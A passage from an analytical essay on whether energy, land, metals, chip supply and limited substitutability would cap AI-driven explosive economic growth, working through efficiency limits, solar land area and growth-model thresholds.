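Copper is harder to judge. In Binder's table, the known resources would run out at 1.7 PW, when panels would cover a little over a quarter of the land. That doesn't support his conclusion that copper would become a limit only after panels covered most of the land. The conclusion fits better with another estimate he uses, of 5 to 6 billion tonnes, which includes undiscovered copper.

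The table also omits everything outside the energy system. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper and are still using nearly all of it, so a hundred copies of today's economy would contain about 80 billion tonnes, far more than any estimate of the world's copper ore. Miners would have to turn to common rock. Copper doesn't form its own minerals at concentrations below about 0.1%, so extracting it from such rock would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting it from ore.

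The economy would have to use aluminium instead of copper. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. The extra size would be inconvenient but workable. Iron is abundant too, so metals probably wouldn't prevent a hundredfold rise in output, although a great many products would have to change within a few years.

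### What might hold up the building

Binder's rates are all maximums, which assume that nothing outside the tables slows construction. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and a reader who reposted the interview commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but offers very little evidence about how likely it is. I think that's right. The objections below are mostly about likelihood.

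Computer chips may be the hardest product to scale up. Replacing the world's 3.5 billion workers would take about 27 million of Binder's eight-chip servers, or some 215 million advanced chips. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on such chips, and it sells only a few dozen a year. Each machine contains parts from a long chain of specialized suppliers. One reader of Part 1 expected chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year.

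Binder replied that chips are a small share of all equipment, so the economy could make up for slow construction by putting much more money into chip factories. Older types of chip, which don't need ASML's best machines, might also be good enough for many jobs. The reader answered that it is unclear whether money can speed up such a complicated industry that much. Binder admitted that he had not looked into it in detail and that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chipmaking with a larger industry. He also thinks that robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer. This seems to me the biggest gap in the technical case.

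Some jobs might also resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That would allow several years of explosive growth, though far less than a hundredfold rise. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

Permits and local opposition can also delay construction, and faster machines don't help with either. Robots might build a power line in a month, but a court case about its route could take years. Neighbours already fight many solar farms, and a hundredfold rise in energy use would put panels across whole regions.

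Binder accepts that regulation would slow construction but doubts that regulation could stop it. He expects that if one country refused robot factories, another would allow them, because output would double every year and a two-year lead would mean four times the production.

This argument is good for factories, which need little space, and for the first part of a rise in energy use. If close-packed solar panels covered a country the size of Saudi Arabia, they could produce about 100 TW, five times what the world uses now. But 100 times present energy use would take 40 million km² of such panels, more than twice the area of Russia. Even a hundredfold rise in useful energy would take 13 million km², and only Russia is that large. One willing government could start an industrial explosion, but to reach 100 times present energy use on solar power, it would need the land of other countries or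 a large part of the ocean.

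## How far efficiency could cut the energy and land needed

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed no gains in efficiency, but better technology could relax the limits on both energy and land. The possible gains vary because physics sets a minimum energy for many kinds of work, and some industries are already close to it. Computers could become hundreds of times more efficient, while the best steelworks use only about twice the minimum energy.

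### Computing

On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, Binder's server uses 400 W to do what a brain does on 20 W.

Silicon chips could eventually do better than the brain. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how little energy a chip could use if engineers kept the present technology (CMOS) but perfected it. Such a chip loses energy mainly by switching transistors and by charging the wires between them:

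$$E = QN + CLNV^2$$

Here *E* is the energy per operation, *Q* is the energy a transistor loses each time it switches, and *N* is the number of switches per operation. *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it holds per volt), *L* is the length of wire per switch, and *V* is the voltage.

Ho and colleagues chose a plausible range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 switches and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule on four-bit numbers, the least precise kind that AI systems use. Adjusted for precision, that is 207 times the efficiency of an Nvidia H100. Binder's server works with eight-bit numbers, which should take about four times as much energy per operation. The limit for eight-bit work is therefore 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, 470 times what the server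 achieves.

A deeper limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961, applies to any machine that erases information. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least this much heat:

$$k_BT\ln2 = 1.38\times10^{-23}\times300\times0.69\approx2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{J}$$

Under Ho and colleagues' most optimistic assumptions, an eight-bit operation needs about 120 switches. If each switch erases a bit, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would use a third of a milliwatt.

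| | Operations per joule | Power for 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's server | 2.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 400 W |
| Human brain, on Carlsmith's central estimate | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 20 W |
| Limit for present chip technology | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.85 W |
| Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.0003 W |

Ordinary chips can't get near the Landauer limit, because random heat would keep flipping bits that hold so little energy. Storing bits reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy than the limit, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

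The 207-fold figure is uncertain by about a factor of five either way. It is also somewhat optimistic, because Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the part of the chip that does arithmetic, and fetching data from memory takes much more energy. The comparison with the brain is even less certain. A perfected chip would need 85 W to match a brain that performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, but Binder's server already needs only 4 W to match one that performs 10<sup>13</sup>.

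The best AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a 20-fold gain would take nine years. A 207-fold gain over the H100, released in 2022, would take 16 years, so chips would reach the limit in the late 2030s.

Nvidia advertises much faster progress. According to Axios, its Blackwell chips deliver up to 50 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation, and the company expects up to another tenfold gain from their successor, Rubin. Together, these gains would be as much as 500-fold, more than twice what Ho and colleagues think possible for the chip itself. Nvidia's figures are probably higher because it measures whole systems on favourable tasks, where better networking and software also help.

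Software has improved faster than chips. The median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Better chips alone would have cut the energy by a factor of 1.4. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better models, software and hardware together could cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown only 2.6-fold.

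A typical prompt is a poor guide to demand, however, because heavier tasks use far more energy. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) lists figures for a typical prompt from three companies: 0.24 Wh from Google, 0.31 Wh from Microsoft and 0.34 Wh from OpenAI. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. By these estimates, a short answer takes 0.34 Wh, an answer with step-by-step reasoning 4.7 Wh, a short video 124 Wh and a task for a coding agent 150 Wh. The agent task uses about 440 times as much energy as the short answer, so replacing short answers with agent tasks would more than cancel a 33-fold gain in efficiency.

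The figure for agents is weak, because it comes from one person's records and relies on an assumption about how much energy the system uses to reread its earlier work. Bahi calculates that even if a billion people each requested 20 short answers and 10 agent tasks a day, the computers would draw 63 GW, or 0.3% of the energy people use now. AI's total energy use is rising despite gains in efficiency, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*).

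Nobody knows how few operations a given piece of thinking needs, so software has no known minimum comparable to the one for chips.

### Metals and other materials

Making metal does have a firm minimum energy requirement, because much of the energy ends up stored in the metal. Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least about 7 billion joules per tonne of iron, whatever the method.

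Binder concludes that the best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the minimum energy. He relies on *World Best Practice Energy Intensity Values for Selected Industrial Sectors* (Worrell and colleagues, 2008), which describes the most efficient processes in commercial use worldwide. Two American government studies, both titled *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities*, provide a check. One covers steel (Jamison, Kramer and colleagues, 2015) and the other covers aluminium (U.S. Department of Energy, 2017). Both give possible savings as percentages of the gap between actual energy use and the minimum, so the minimum can be calculated. The table shows energy use as a multiple of that minimum.

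| | US steel | US aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use in 2010 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Best existing technology everywhere | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Methods still in development | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The result for steel agrees with Binder, but the one for aluminium is less favourable, partly because the aluminium study includes shaping the metal, which takes far more energy in practice than the theoretical minimum. Hot rolling steel, for example, uses about 2 billion joules per tonne against a minimum of 0.03 billion. Aluminium smelting alone fits Binder's factor of two fairly well. The world average is 13.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, according to *1.5 °C pathways for the Global Industry Classification (GICS) sectors*, and the minimum is about 6.

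Most other metals have more room for improvement. *The Materials Science behind Sustainable Metals and Alloys* estimates that extracting them is less than 10% efficient. But the waste is hard to avoid when the metal is thinly spread through rock. Producing a tonne of copper requires digging up and crushing roughly 200 tonnes of ore, and the ore is getting poorer. *A key feedback loop* projects that the energy needed to mine and concentrate copper will triple by 2050, so copper production is becoming less efficient.

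Steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium account for most of the energy used to make materials. Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues asked in *The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (2013) whether industry could cut the energy per tonne of these five by 75%, regardless of cost. They found that even using the best technology everywhere and recycling aggressively would cut it by only 50 to 56%, slightly more than doubling efficiency.

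Explosive growth would prevent much of that gain. Melting steel scrap takes about a fifth of the energy of making steel from ore, but scrap comes from products made years ago. If steel output grew by 30% a year and products lasted 20 years, output would be 190 times what it was when today's scrap was new, so scrap could supply only about 0.5% of the steel. If machines wore out after two years, scrap could supply up to 59%, but the economy would have to make far more steel to replace them.

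Progress also slows as plants approach the minimum. Chinese steelmakers cut their energy use per tonne by 4.3% a year from 1995 to 2000, 1.8% a year from 2000 to 2005 and 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2010, according to *Advances in Energy Conservation of China Steel Industry*.

### Heat, transport and electricity

Keeping a building warm has no comparable minimum, because a perfectly insulated room would never need heating. Moving goods between two places at the same height has none either. On such a trip, a vehicle uses energy only to overcome friction and air resistance and to replace what it loses in braking.

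Cullen, Allwood and Borgstein (2011), in *Reducing energy demand*, examined the world's buildings, vehicles and factories and estimated that better design could in practice avoid 73% of global energy use, a 3.7-fold gain. The changes include triple glazing, wall insulation 300 millimetres thick, cars that weigh no more than 300 kilograms and lids on saucepans (New Scientist, *Efficiency could cut world energy use over 70 per cent*, 2011).

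That estimate is generous about what people would do, but not about what is technically possible. In a scenario by Arnulf Grubler and colleagues, cited by the British research centre CREDS, world energy demand falls by 40%. The IEA's estimate of the savings from known uses of AI is smaller still, at 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that reaches final users.

Some of the savings Cullen and colleagues identified would also matter less in an economy of machines, because robots don't cook and few of them need warm rooms. However, driverless vehicles could save energy by going slowly, since halving the speed cuts the energy lost to air resistance over a given distance by three-quarters. But goods would then spend longer on the road, which is costly when the economy doubles every two or three years.

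Replacing fuel with electricity brings a separate gain:

| Activity | With fuel | With electricity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Engine turns 25% of the energy into motion | Battery and motor turn about 75% into motion | 3 |
| Heating a building | Boiler gives 0.9 units of heat per unit of fuel | Heat pump gives about 3 per unit of electricity | 3.3 |
| Making steel from ore | About 20 billion joules per tonne | About 13 billion, using hydrogen from water | 1.5 |

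Computers and aluminium smelters already run on electricity, so replacing coal with solar saves energy only at the power station, where a coal plant wastes 60% of its fuel. Electrification can even raise energy use, as *A key feedback loop* finds for copper. Ember estimates that two-thirds of today's energy is wasted, which implies an average efficiency gain of about threefold. The earlier calculations for a 1,000-fold rise in useful energy already include this gain, so it can't raise those limits further.

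Switching from petrol to nuclear electricity would leave roughly as much waste heat as before, because reactors release so much heat. The full gain requires solar, wind or water power.

The savings Cullen and colleagues found come mainly from the design of buildings, vehicles and factories, while electrification replaces engines, boilers and power stations. The two gains therefore mostly multiply, giving a combined gain of about 11-fold for today's mix of activities. That is close to the best known engineering could achieve. An economy that mainly made metal and machinery would gain less.

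### Land for buildings, panels and food

Factories with ten floors instead of one could fit 100 times the floor space onto ten times the land, if they could get rid of the heat. Ten floors of computers at the density of Meta's Louisiana campus would release 2,200 watts per square metre of ground. Removing that heat by evaporation would take a layer of water about 28 metres deep each year, many times the rainfall of even the wettest cities. Chips 20 times more efficient would reduce this to 1.4 metres, so using less energy also makes it easier to use less land.

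Farming offers the largest land savings because it occupies about 51 million km², roughly a third of all land. Nathaniel Mueller and colleagues estimated in 2012 that better use of fertilizer and irrigation could raise the harvests of most major crops by 45 to 70%. Farmers could then grow the present harvest on 5 to 7 million km² less cropland.

Changing what people eat would free far more land. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek calculated in 2018 that if everybody gave up meat, dairy and eggs, farms would need 31 million km² less land, a cut of about three-quarters. Most of that land is pasture, and some of it is too dry or steep for crops but suitable for solar panels.

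Food production could also leave the land almost entirely. Some bacteria live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, and a Finnish company, Solar Foods, uses them to make a protein powder. The food that 8.2 billion people eat contains about 1 TW of energy:

$$8.2\times10^{9}\times120\ \text{W}\approx1\ \text{TW}$$

If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food, feeding everyone this way would take 5 TW. Solar farms like those built now could supply that from 0.5 million km², one-hundredth of today's farmland. Growing ordinary crops indoors under lamps would take about 50 TW, because plants store only a few per cent of the light as food. That is more than double the 20 TW people use now, but it would be only 2.5% of energy use if the total grew 100-fold. The need for food, unlike most other needs, would hardly grow with economic output.

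Bacterial powder falls far short of a full diet, and nobody produces it at close to this scale. People may also refuse to eat it, or prefer to turn the farmland back into forest.

The savings on energy, panels and cities all affect how large the economy could grow on the available land. If cities become *c* times as compact, and each unit of output takes *e* times less energy, the earlier formula becomes

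$$\text{room for output}=\frac{A}{\dfrac{1.5}{c}+\dfrac{20}{e\,p}}$$

where *A* is again the available land and *p* the power density. The table starts from the best case that spares both farmland and forest, with cities ten times as compact as today's and panels without gaps, and adds one improvement at a time.

| Improvement, added to those above | Available land (million km²) | Land needed for present output (million km²) | Room for output |
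|---|---|---|---|
| Compact cities and close-packed panels | 41.5 | 0.55 | 75 |
| Electric machines need a third of the energy | 41.5 | 0.28 | 150 |
| Panels reach 43% efficiency, or 95 W/m² | 41.5 | 0.22 | 190 |
| Food production leaves the farmland | 92.5 | 0.22 | 420 |

Efficiency could therefore raise the limit on land more than fivefold without clearing any forest. The last row is extreme, since cities would cover 63 million km² and solar panels most of the rest. The panels would produce 2.8 PW and warm the Earth by roughly 1 to 2.5 °C, depending on how much sunlight the ground reflected before they covered it.

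### How much time efficiency buys

If output grows by 30% a year while the energy needed per unit of output falls by a fraction *d* each year, energy use reaches *M* times its present level after

$$t=\frac{\ln M}{\ln\left[1.3\,(1-d)\right]}\ \text{years}$$

The last column of the table shows how much more efficient the economy would have to be by the time its energy use had risen 100-fold.

| Annual fall in energy per unit of output | Years to 10-fold energy use | Years to 100-fold | Years to 1,000-fold | Gain in efficiency by the 100-fold point |
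|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 17.6 | 26.3 | none |
| 2% | 9.5 | 19.0 | 28.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 5% | 10.9 | 21.8 | 32.7 | 3-fold |
| 10% | 14.7 | 29.3 | 44.0 | 22-fold |
| 20% | 58.7 | 117 | 176 | 240-billion-fold |

An improvement of 2% a year, which is fast for a whole economy, delays the 100-fold point by less than a year and a half. An improvement of 20% a year would delay it by a century, but the economy would have to become 240 billion times more efficient, which no physical industry could do. Even if chips could become 470 times more efficient, they would reach that limit after 28 years at that rate.

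The total efficiency gain that physics and engineering allow ultimately determines how much longer growth can last. If the economy achieves a total gain of *G* before reaching the limit, that gain adds ln *G* / ln 1.3 years of growth at 30% a year, however fast it comes. A tenfold gain adds 8.8 years.

| Source of the gain | Total gain | Extra years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Best technology and recycling for materials | 2.2 | 3.0 |
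| Solar electricity in place of fuel | 3 | 4.2 |
| Better buildings, vehicles and factories | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Electricity and better design together | 11 | 9.1 |
| Computers as efficient as a brain | 20 | 11.4 |
| Computers at the limit of present chip technology | 470 | 23.5 |

Each row assumes the improvement applies to all of an economy's energy use. The figure for materials also assumes more scrap than would be available during explosive growth.

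Fast growth would help new designs spread. At 30% growth a year, more than nine-tenths of all equipment would be less than nine years old, whereas today's power stations and buildings last for decades. But fast growth would make many efficient designs a bad investment. If another factory returns 30% a year, few owners will pay for insulation that returns 10%, or for a heat-recovery system that delays the opening of a steelworks. Energy would have to become much more expensive before most owners made these investments, and it probably would as the economy approached a limit.

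The benefit of more efficient chips, like that of moving computers into space, depends on the share of energy used for computing. If the share is below 2%, as Binder's central assumptions imply, the economy would gain only about four weeks of growth even if computers needed no energy. If it is about 60%, the high end of Carlsmith's range, making chips 470 times more efficient would make the whole economy 2.5 times more efficient, equivalent to three and a half years of growth.

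Efficiency would make a large difference only if growth came mostly from computing. Suppose that 99% of the energy ran AI systems doing research, design or entertainment, and 1% covered everything physical, including making the servers. Perfecting the chips would then make the economy 83 times more energy-efficient and allow about 17 more years of growth. An economy that grew by making steel, robots and more factories would get perhaps three to seven more years, because it would still have to break the same chemical bonds in every tonne of ore.

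## Whether output can keep growing when energy and land cannot

Besides building better machines, an economy that runs short of energy or land can use more of other inputs instead, as when a taller building fits more floor space on the same land. It can also produce different things, such as concerts, which take less energy than cars. Economists call both of these substitution. If substitution is easy, a limit on energy or land only slows growth, but if it is hard, output stops growing soon after the scarce input does.

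### The 0.68 threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu use a model in which growth can accelerate even if some inputs never expand, provided those inputs aren't too important. It has two equations:

$$Y=AK^{\beta}\qquad\qquad\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{-\phi}I^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, and *K* is everything that output can buy, including machine workers. The exponent *β* measures the returns to those inputs. Doubling them doubles output if *β* is 1, but raises it by only 41% if *β* is 0.5. In the second equation, *I* is research effort, and *φ* measures how quickly advances become harder to find. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*λ*/*φ*</sup>. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate *λ*/*φ* at about 0.32 for the United States, so *A* would eventually rise by about 25%.

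An economy that doubles both its machines and its research therefore multiplies its output by 2<sup>*β*+0.32</sup>. If *β* is above 0.68, output more than doubles, so it grows faster than the stock of machines, and the economy can expand faster in the next round.

Energy and land determine how far *β* falls below 1. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, the standard textbook case, a fixed input *F* enters like this:

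$$Y=AK^{\beta}F^{1-\beta}$$

If each input earns what it adds to output, its share of income equals its exponent in the production function, however scarce it becomes. So growth accelerates only if the owners of energy and land receive less than 32% of all income.

They now receive much less. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, put the cost of fossil fuels at about 3% of American output in 1949. The share jumped after the oil shocks of the 1970s and fell back after 1981, with no clear trend over the whole period. Estimates of all consumer spending on energy, including electricity, range from 5 to 10%. Ákos Valentinyi and Berthold Herrendorf estimated in 2008 that land earns about 5% of American income. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell in June 2026, said that all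 owners of machines, land and companies together receive 30 to 40%, so land's share must be smaller.

Energy and land together therefore take roughly 8 to 15% of income, less than half the model's maximum. Doubling everything else would multiply output by 2.3 if their share were 10%, but if it were 40%, output would rise only 1.9-fold and growth would slow.

### Hammond's objections

Samuel Hammond criticized this reasoning in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He pointed out that in such models, output rises to infinity if returns are slightly above 1, but growth eventually fades out if they are slightly below. Because of this sensitivity, economists usually treat them as toy models.

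He is right about the very long run, but the knife edge matters less over a hundredfold expansion. Suppose nobody has any new ideas and fixed inputs take 10% of income. If the economy reinvests a constant share of output, its stock of machines grows at a rate proportional to output per machine, *Y*/*K*, and so to *K*<sup>−0.1</sup>. By the time the stock has grown 100-fold, its growth rate has fallen by 37%, say from 50% a year to 32%, but most of the explosive growth has already happened.

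Hammond's stronger objection is to the 0.32 return on research. He expects it to trend towards zero, because each additional AI researcher will add less than the one before. If the return fell to 0.1, the threshold for fixed inputs would fall to 10% of income, and today's energy and land might already take more than that.

Hammond's main evidence is that American research productivity halves every 13 years. But the estimate of 0.32 already includes that decline. For him to be right, ideas would have to become harder to find at an increasing rate. Trammell told Epoch AI that he used to believe this, because ancient population records suggest that ideas once got no harder to find. He now thinks the comparison is unsound, since ancient growth mostly produced more people while modern growth mostly produces new kinds of goods.

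Trammell also worries that research may be too slow. Engineers can improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes, however many of them work on it. Doubling research eventually brings a 25% gain, but that may come too late for an economy that doubles every year or two. But much of the delay in research comes from people having to explain things to one another, which a few very large artificial minds might avoid.

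Hammond also cites work by Thomas Philippon, who found that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. American productivity has broken from its trend only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity spread through industry. On this view, AI would increase the yearly amount, producing a dramatic speed-up that later fades, and Hammond struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. The pattern is a reasonable guide to economies whose workforce grows slowly. But it's weak evidence about a future in which someone could multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold, because that wasn't possible during the period it covers.

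In Erdil and Besiroglu's second model, growth needs no new ideas. If an AI system that replaces a worker costs $15,000 and the economy saves a fifth of its income, output grows by 30% a year because the number of workers grows at that rate. This answers the objections about research, but the model doesn't include energy or land.

### When nothing can replace the scarce input

Constant income shares are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in a Cobb–Douglas economy. If it is below 1, a scarce input takes a growing share of income and becomes a bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5, and a fixed input that starts with 10% of income, output is

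$$Y=\frac{1}{\dfrac{0.9}{X}+\dfrac{0.1}{F}}$$

where *X* is everything that can expand and both inputs start at 1. As *X* grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks to nothing, and output approaches 10*F*. If *F* never changes, output stops at 10 times its starting level, even with an infinite number of robots. If *F* can rise 100-fold, output stops at 1,000 times. The table compares this case with easier substitution, always with *F* fixed at 1.

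| Expandable inputs | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Fixed input's share of income | Output, elasticity 1 | Fixed input's share | Output, elasticity 2 | Fixed input's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 7.9 | 10% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 63 | 10% | 83 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% | 501 | 10% | 816 | 0.4% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the fixed input's share passes 32% when output has risen only 3.2-fold. So today's small shares can't show that growth would keep accelerating, because energy and land are still fairly plentiful.

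New technology would raise the ceiling, since *A* multiplies the whole expression. But once output is close to the ceiling, growth can come only from new ideas. Doubling research then adds 25% to output, which is not enough to fund the next doubling, so growth fades.

For a fixed input with an initial income share *s* and an elasticity *σ* below 1, the ceiling is

$$\frac{Y_{\max}}{F}=s^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

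| Elasticity | Ceiling if the share starts at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 160,000 | 10,000 | 625 |

The elasticity matters far more than the share. At an elasticity of 0.1, energy and land limit output almost as strictly as if every unit of output needed a fixed amount of each. At 0.8, they allow so much output that something else would limit it first.

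Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same mathematics to jobs that machines can't do. If a tenth of tasks can't be automated and the elasticity is 0.5, output can rise 100-fold rather than tenfold, because the people freed from other tasks move to the remaining ones. When land and sunlight are the fixed inputs, the tenfold ceiling applies, because surplus robots can dig, build and invent but can't become land or sunlight.

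They also consider an elasticity as low as a third pessimistic, because studies of machines and workers find values between 0.45 and 0.87. That judgment is reasonable for automation, but those studies don't measure the elasticity for energy.

### How easily energy and land can be replaced

How easily the economy can substitute other inputs for energy depends on how long it has to adjust. Hassler and colleagues find an elasticity close to zero in annual American data. When the price of fuel doubles, firms use nearly as much as before, so the share of output spent on fuel nearly doubles. That share has followed the price closely, whereas an elasticity of 1 would have kept it constant. Substitution is easier over longer periods, and economic models of climate policy typically assume an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5 over five to ten years.

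Casey (2017) explains the difference with a putty-clay model, in which a firm can choose how much energy a machine will use before building it but can't change this afterward. In an economy growing by 30% a year, most machines would be only a few years old, so the economy would reach the higher, long-run elasticity sooner than today's economy does.

Research can make substitution easier still. Hassler and colleagues found that energy-saving technology in the United States barely advanced for decades, then improved rapidly when oil prices jumped in the 1970s, while other productivity growth slowed. They conclude that researchers turn to saving whatever is scarce. In their model, giving up some growth in the productivity of labour and machines allows faster growth in energy efficiency, and the ratio of the two cost shares determines how much faster. If energy takes 7% of income, giving up 0.1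 percentage points of ordinary productivity growth adds about 1.3 points to growth in energy efficiency.

This keeps energy's cost share from rising indefinitely. In the model, fossil energy's long-run share is about 7%, and consumption grows by 1.9% a year even as fuel use eventually declines. Without research into saving energy, the share would climb to 100%. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), a global model by the same three economists, similarly finds that substitution is hard in the short run but much easier in the long run, and that cost shares are fairly stable.

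That is good evidence about an economy growing by 2% a year over some decades. It can't settle what happens after that, because the trade-off between the two kinds of research puts no limit on energy efficiency. If energy use stayed constant while output grew by 1.9% a year, output per unit of energy would have to rise about 1,900-fold in 400 years. A steelworks that already uses only twice the minimum energy can at most double its output per unit of energy. For physical goods, the elasticity must therefore fall towards zero as the best machines approach their limits, whatever its earlier value.

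For land, most of the evidence comes from housing, where builders can replace land with taller or denser buildings. Older studies mostly found elasticities between about 0.5 and 1 for this substitution. More recently, Pierre-Philippe Combes, Gilles Duranton and Laurent Gobillon studied new houses in France and found that a Cobb–Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1, fits reasonably well. Land would be much harder to replace in an economy that runs on solar farms, because solar panels can't be stacked. Once the panels are close together, only better cells can replace land, and cell efficiency has a limit.

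### Energy use per unit of output

Murphy found that the world's energy intensity (energy use divided by output) fell by 1.1% a year between the 1960s and about 2020. The Energy Institute's 75-year record shows the same rate. In 2025 the world economy grew by a little over 3% and energy use by 1.7%, so intensity fell by about 1.5%. At the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, governments had agreed to aim for a fall of more than 4% a year by 2030.

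Such figures describe relative decoupling, in which energy use grows more slowly than output. Absolute decoupling, in which output grows while energy use falls, has happened only in some countries. Britain uses about a quarter less energy than it did in 2000, although its economy is more than a third larger. Part of the saving is energy use that has moved abroad, because rich countries now import goods that they used to make. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland that reached the same conclusion. The world as a whole cannot cut its energy use by importing goods, and that use is still rising.

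If energy use hit a ceiling and the energy used per unit of output kept falling at its historical rate, output would grow by about 1.1% a year. That would be a disappointing slowdown from ordinary growth of 3%, and it would end explosive growth in an economy that had been growing by 30% a year.

Greater efficiency also tends to make people use more. An engine that needs half the fuel makes each journey cheaper, so people travel further and save less fuel than they expected. Energy economists call this the rebound effect. If energy is the whole cost of a service and *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, doubling efficiency multiplies energy use by 2<sup>*ε*−1</sup>:

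| Price elasticity of demand | Change in energy use when efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| 0 | −50% |
| 0.5 | −29% |
| 1 | none |
| 1.5 | +41% |

The last row is the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's use of coal. The paradox doesn't always hold. Patel gives the counterexample of farming, where food became far cheaper but people still stop eating when they have had enough. Studies of driving usually find that 10 to 30% of the fuel saving expected from more efficient cars is lost. The effect on a whole economy is larger, because people spend the money they save on other things that take energy. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and concluded that these economy-wide rebounds may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings.

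AI may be more like coal than food. Patel says smarter models have made each H100 chip more useful, so renting one costs more now than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are much better and far more computing power exists. This is unusual, because for decades computing's share of the economy shrank while the number of transistors grew enormously.

In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, Herrmann-Pillath (2025) argues against explosive growth partly because of rebound effects: more efficient AI will be used more, which will increase energy consumption and heat. He also argues that faster innovation will make products obsolete sooner, which will increase mining and waste. In his view, better design can't free computers from thermodynamic limits, because real machines can never reach even the Landauer limit and no computer can solve the problem of finding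 the most efficient AI.

He gives no figures for any of this, so his conclusion that AI can't cause explosive growth doesn't follow. Engineers can find a better chip without finding the best possible one, and they have done so for 60 years. A tenfold rise in energy use would be enough for almost nine years of explosive growth and would warm the planet by only about 0.3 °C. His point about rapid obsolescence is stronger, because an economy that replaces its machines every few years needs far more metal.

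Rebound is a failure when the goal is to reduce energy use. But if total use has already reached an enforced limit, rebound can't raise it, and the extra journeys or computations that efficiency makes possible add to output.

### Murphy's argument that growth must end

Murphy also argues that decoupling can't continue indefinitely, even if much of the economy uses hardly any physical resources. If physical goods make up half the economy when energy use stops growing, and total output keeps growing tenfold each century, all the growth must come from things like counselling, art and professional services. Physical goods would fall to 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200.

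Murphy thinks this is absurd. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, although nobody can live without them and their supply can't expand. One person could afford to buy them all and then raise the price. Murphy concludes that their share of the economy can't fall below some minimum, and that total output stops growing when the share reaches it. If the minimum were 25%, for example, the economy could at most double after energy use levelled off.

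Murphy first made the argument in a blog post, *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, about a dinner with an unnamed economics professor. In the post, the professor says energy might become too cheap to matter, but when questioned he accepts that spending on it would not fall below about 1% of output. Murphy wrote the conversation from memory and says he remembered his own side better.

Economists have two good replies. The first is that nobody could buy up the world's energy at today's price, because each purchase would make the rest more expensive. The second is that things people can't live without are often cheap. Drinking water takes up a tiny part of most household budgets in rich countries, because its price depends on how much people would pay for one more litre.

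The more important reply is that growth doesn't require energy's share to shrink at all. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Murphy on Growth Limits*, uses the Cobb–Douglas function, with *E* for energy and *N* for everything else:

$$U=E^{a}N^{1-a}$$

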